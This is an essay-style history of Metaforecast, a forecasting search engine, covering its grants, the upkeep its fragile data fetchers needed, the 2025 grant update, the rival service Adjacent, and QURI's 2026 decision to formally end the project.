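In December 2021, Scott Alexander gave Sempere $10,000 through ACX Grants, which had received 656 applications. He wrote in *ACX Grants Results* that the money was for continued work on the site and its Twitter bot. He also made two $5,000 grants with similar aims, one for a wiki about forecasting and one for writing Metaculus questions.

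QURI had far more money. By June 2022 it had received over $650,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $200,000 from the FTX Future Fund, according to *Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. But this had to pay for all of QURI's work, and it does not seem to have published how much it spent on Metaforecast.

Sempere hired a developer, presumably paid at least partly from the grant. The published summary of his 2022 report to Alexander does not name the developer, who was very probably Vyacheslav (Slava) Matyuhin. *Metaforecast late 2022 update* credits Matyuhin with the move to TypeScript and GraphQL, which made up much of the rebuild. Most of that work was done between late March and early June 2022, and QURI's *About* page says Matyuhin joined the organisation that year.

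By November the developer had left for other forecasting-related work. This also fits Matyuhin, who became QURI's full-time engineer on Squiggle. If he was the developer, he left Metaforecast for another project in the same small organisation. According to QURI's own history, Squiggle became a larger focus in 2022.

Sempere was then doing most of the development in his spare time, and he warned readers that progress would be slower. He told potential volunteers that their contributions would be "counterfactual", meaning the work probably wouldn't happen without them.

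The exact date Sempere left QURI's staff is unclear. He joined in 2020 and stayed for a few years, followed by Matyuhin, which suggests he left in 2022 or 2023. His remark about spare time could mean that he had already left by November 2022, or only that Metaforecast was no longer part of his job. He later set up a consultancy and used its profits to start Sentinel, a team that watches for large-scale risks.

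### Why an index needs constant repair

An ordinary program can run for years with little attention if nothing around it changes, but Metaforecast's sources could change at any time.

The fetcher for Good Judgment's superforecasts, for example, read them from a public web page by relying on details of its layout. It split the text of a table cell wherever there were three tabs in a row, and took the fourth piece as the question's title. It looked for the background text after the word "BACKGROUND:" and the probability before a percent sign in the table's fourth column. A web designer at Good Judgment who didn't know Metaforecast existed could have broken the fetcher by tidying up the page. Sempere had the program print a message that began "Failing is not unexpected" and pointed to a script for collecting the forecasts manually.

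The fetcher for Good Judgment Open had other weak points. When its login cookie expired, it stopped until somebody logged in and copied a new one. It recognised the end of the list by the words "No questions match your filter", so it would have missed the end if the site had reworded that sentence. It waited one to two seconds before looking up each question. The code comment on this delay reads "don't be as noticeable", so Sempere evidently thought the site might object to heavy automated use.

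Some failures were invisible to visitors. If the Good Judgment Open fetcher hit an error on a single question, it logged the error and left the question out of the results.

Platforms that cooperated with Metaforecast also took work to support. Metaculus had given it permission to use its forecasts but limited how fast programs could request data, so in March 2022 Sempere had to make the fetcher read Metaculus's error messages and wait as long as they specified. In October he added some checks on the Metaculus data, then noted in frustration ("Aarg") that they didn't work because the program was checking many questions at once. Insight Prediction helped him fix problems with its API.

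A newer version of Kalshi's API required an account that only a "US person" could create. QURI is based mainly in Berkeley, California, so finding one can't have been very hard, but somebody still had to open the account and adapt the fetcher. When QURI archived the code repository in March 2025, the project's to-do list still included Good Judgment and Kalshi under an entry for updating broken fetchers.

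Metaforecast launched with 14 sources. As a rough illustration, if each changes something important once every two years, someone has to make seven repairs a year before adding any new features. If each repair takes a month, there will usually be one broken fetcher or none, but if it takes six months because the maintainer has another job, about three of the 14 sources will be broken at any given time.

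The actual rate may have been lower. The project's notes from its first four years include about five such problems with the launch sources: CSET Foretell changed its name to INFER, Sempere retired the Hypermind fetcher, Metaculus limited requests and later needed an updated fetcher, and the Good Judgment fetcher broke. A rate of seven a year would have meant 28. However, the notes were not meant as a complete record of repairs, and they would leave out anything Sempere fixed in ten minutes. They also show that the index kept growing, and each new platform added another fetcher to maintain.

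The website needed upkeep too. After the rebuild it used more than 70 software libraries, whose makers regularly released new versions. One item on the to-do list was an upgrade to the March 2022 release of React, React 18, the library used to build the site's pages. The developers had worked around a bug elsewhere in the software and had to deal with that first. The item was still on the list three years later. The site also ran on four outside services, one each for search, the website, the database and the daily downloads.

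### Nobody's main project

It is hard to say who was in charge of Metaforecast after 2022. QURI named itself the current maintainer on the site's About page, but Sempere was still involved. The June 2025 report on his grant uses "we" for the people behind the site and discusses the burden of maintaining it.

The developers' to-do list had included "Find a long-term mantainer for this project" since at least October 2022. The item was still there in March 2025, when QURI was the official maintainer. A new maintainer would have had to work on every platform's fetcher, probably unpaid, for a site with an unknown number of users.

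QURI moved Metaforecast's code into the repository that already held Squiggle, saying this would make maintenance easier for its team. It made the old repository, which by then contained 622 recorded changes, read-only on 7 March 2025.

A shared repository like this, called a monorepo, lets several projects use the same tools and components, and each project can use improvements to them without waiting for a separate release. This made sense for Metaforecast, which already used Squiggle's language package and could now be maintained by the people who worked on Squiggle. But it didn't make the fetchers less fragile, because the changes that broke them came from outside QURI.

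Metaforecast does not seem to have been a high priority after it moved to QURI's *Squiggle* repository. The repository's description mentions it, but the introduction for developers lists only two applications, Squiggle's documentation website and Squiggle Hub, where people save and share their models. Gooen's June 2026 announcement also omits Metaforecast from its list of software QURI had created. Either omission could be an oversight, but both fit the lack of attention to the fetchers.

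### The 2025 verdict

The grant report in *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* describes Metaforecast in June 2025 as still online and "occasionally" maintained, and calls maintenance over the previous couple of years "costly". It doesn't specify whether this means money, time or both. Four hosted services can cost a noticeable amount each month, but time was probably the larger part, given how much the fetchers needed fixing.

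By this point the site had been online for more than four years, though its makers had expected to support it for only one. Alexander reported that the wiki, one of the two smaller forecasting projects he funded in 2021, also still existed but was "not very active".

The same report suggests that people who wanted forecasting data through an API might now be better off with Adjacent, a newer service at adj.news, because its maintainer "has more energy". It adds that this might change.

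The maintainer was Lucas Kohorst, a developer who had launched the service in 2024. Kohorst wrote in *Forward Looking News Driven by Prediction Markets and Forecasting Platforms* that users could query more than 40,000 markets and find news related to each. He worked alone. When he applied for funding before the 2024 US election, he said he was paying for the project himself and working on it "on the nights and weekends". Sempere had been in almost the same position two years earlier, so the caution about Kohorst's energy was reasonable.

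Adjacent may have had fewer sources to maintain. QuickNode's *Adjacent News*, an entry in the software company's directory, names Kalshi, Polymarket, Manifold and Metaculus. There may be others, but four sources would need only two repairs a year at the rate in the illustrative calculation. A service can reach 40,000 markets with so few sources because a few platforms have most of the questions, but its users may not find forecasts from smaller sources, such as Good Judgment's superforecasters.

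The same entry lists financial institutions and cryptocurrency developers among Adjacent's intended users. They are more likely to pay for data than Metaforecast's readers were, so Adjacent might earn an income that Metaforecast never had.

Adjacent seems to have outlasted Metaforecast, though the evidence is not conclusive. It was publishing charts and analyses as late as 29 October 2025, and by then Kohorst was no longer the only person doing so. QuickNode's directory still listed the service in mid-2026, but a directory entry can stay up after a service has closed.

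### The closure

Gooen announced on 19 June 2026 that QURI would stop developing software and doing research. In *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, he wrote that he would start a job in AI safety at Google DeepMind the following week. He had felt constrained by how much computing power QURI could afford and had become more worried that advanced AI would arrive soon. His departure left QURI with no full-time employees.

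He wrote that QURI would now formally end Metaforecast and Foretold, which "haven't been functioning for some time". Foretold was QURI's own forecasting platform and had been one of Metaforecast's original 14 sources.

A year earlier, the grant report had said that Metaforecast was online and occasionally maintained. It may have stopped working between the two statements. Or both may have been true in June 2025, since a website can load normally but show old probabilities because its daily updates have failed. That would be a serious failure for a search engine that promised current forecasts. QURI does not seem to have said when the updates stopped or whether a particular fault ended them.

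QURI decided to keep Guesstimate, Squiggle Hub and RoastMyPost. It would pay for hosting, install security updates and review outside contributions when it could. Gooen said QURI had enough committed funding for at least four years of basic maintenance. He considered Guesstimate and Squiggle the two most important, and described them as cheap and fairly simple to keep running. He expected the costs to fall.

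The costs differ largely because the tools get their data in different ways. People who use Guesstimate and Squiggle enter their own numbers, and the software calculates the result. A Guesstimate model left alone for a year would still give the same answer for the same inputs, while an unmaintained index of forecasts would fill with closed questions and outdated prices. But cost was probably not the only reason for the decision. Gooen also noted that researchers he considered impactful still used Guesstimate and Squiggle, and he made no such claim about Metaforecast.

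### Money, and offers to take over

QURI could not easily have hired someone to look after its weaker projects. In the discussion below the announcement, Gooen wrote that fundraising had been "definitely not trivial", although QURI had mostly asked for much less than $1 million, a year at a time. Most funders connected with effective altruism were now focused on areas such as technical AI safety and biological risks.

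Two funders had taken an interest in QURI's kind of work, but in Gooen's words "both closed fairly quickly". The first was the FTX Future Fund, which ended when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. The second was a forecasting fund at Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Gooen thought money from people connected with the AI company Anthropic might help, but he had not seen this happen yet.

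A business might also have paid for maintenance. Asked why QURI had not turned Guesstimate and Squiggle into companies, Gooen replied that the market was small and that reaching a larger one would probably have meant changing the products. He also thought a commercial focus would have made them less useful to the researchers he wanted to help, and he was less motivated to sell to companies. He did not discuss Metaforecast, but the first two reasons apply to it at least as well.

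Gooen invited anyone interested in reviving or maintaining any of the projects to contact him. The next day Dawn Drescher, who was trying to return to AI safety grantmaking, offered to take over all of QURI. She wanted to turn it into an incubator for new projects, with less emphasis on quantification, and estimated this would cost about $1 million over two years. Gooen was willing to talk, but he warned her that QURI had no staff and little intellectual property to hand over, and that raising the money might be hard. He thought a takeover made most sense for someone who wanted Guesstimate or Squiggle, and he was hesitant even about that.

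Nobody in the discussion offered to take over Metaforecast. Sempere's only comment was "End of an era". Nobody seems to have publicly offered to do so since. The code is open source, so anyone may restart the service, but they would have to check every fetcher first and keep checking them afterwards.
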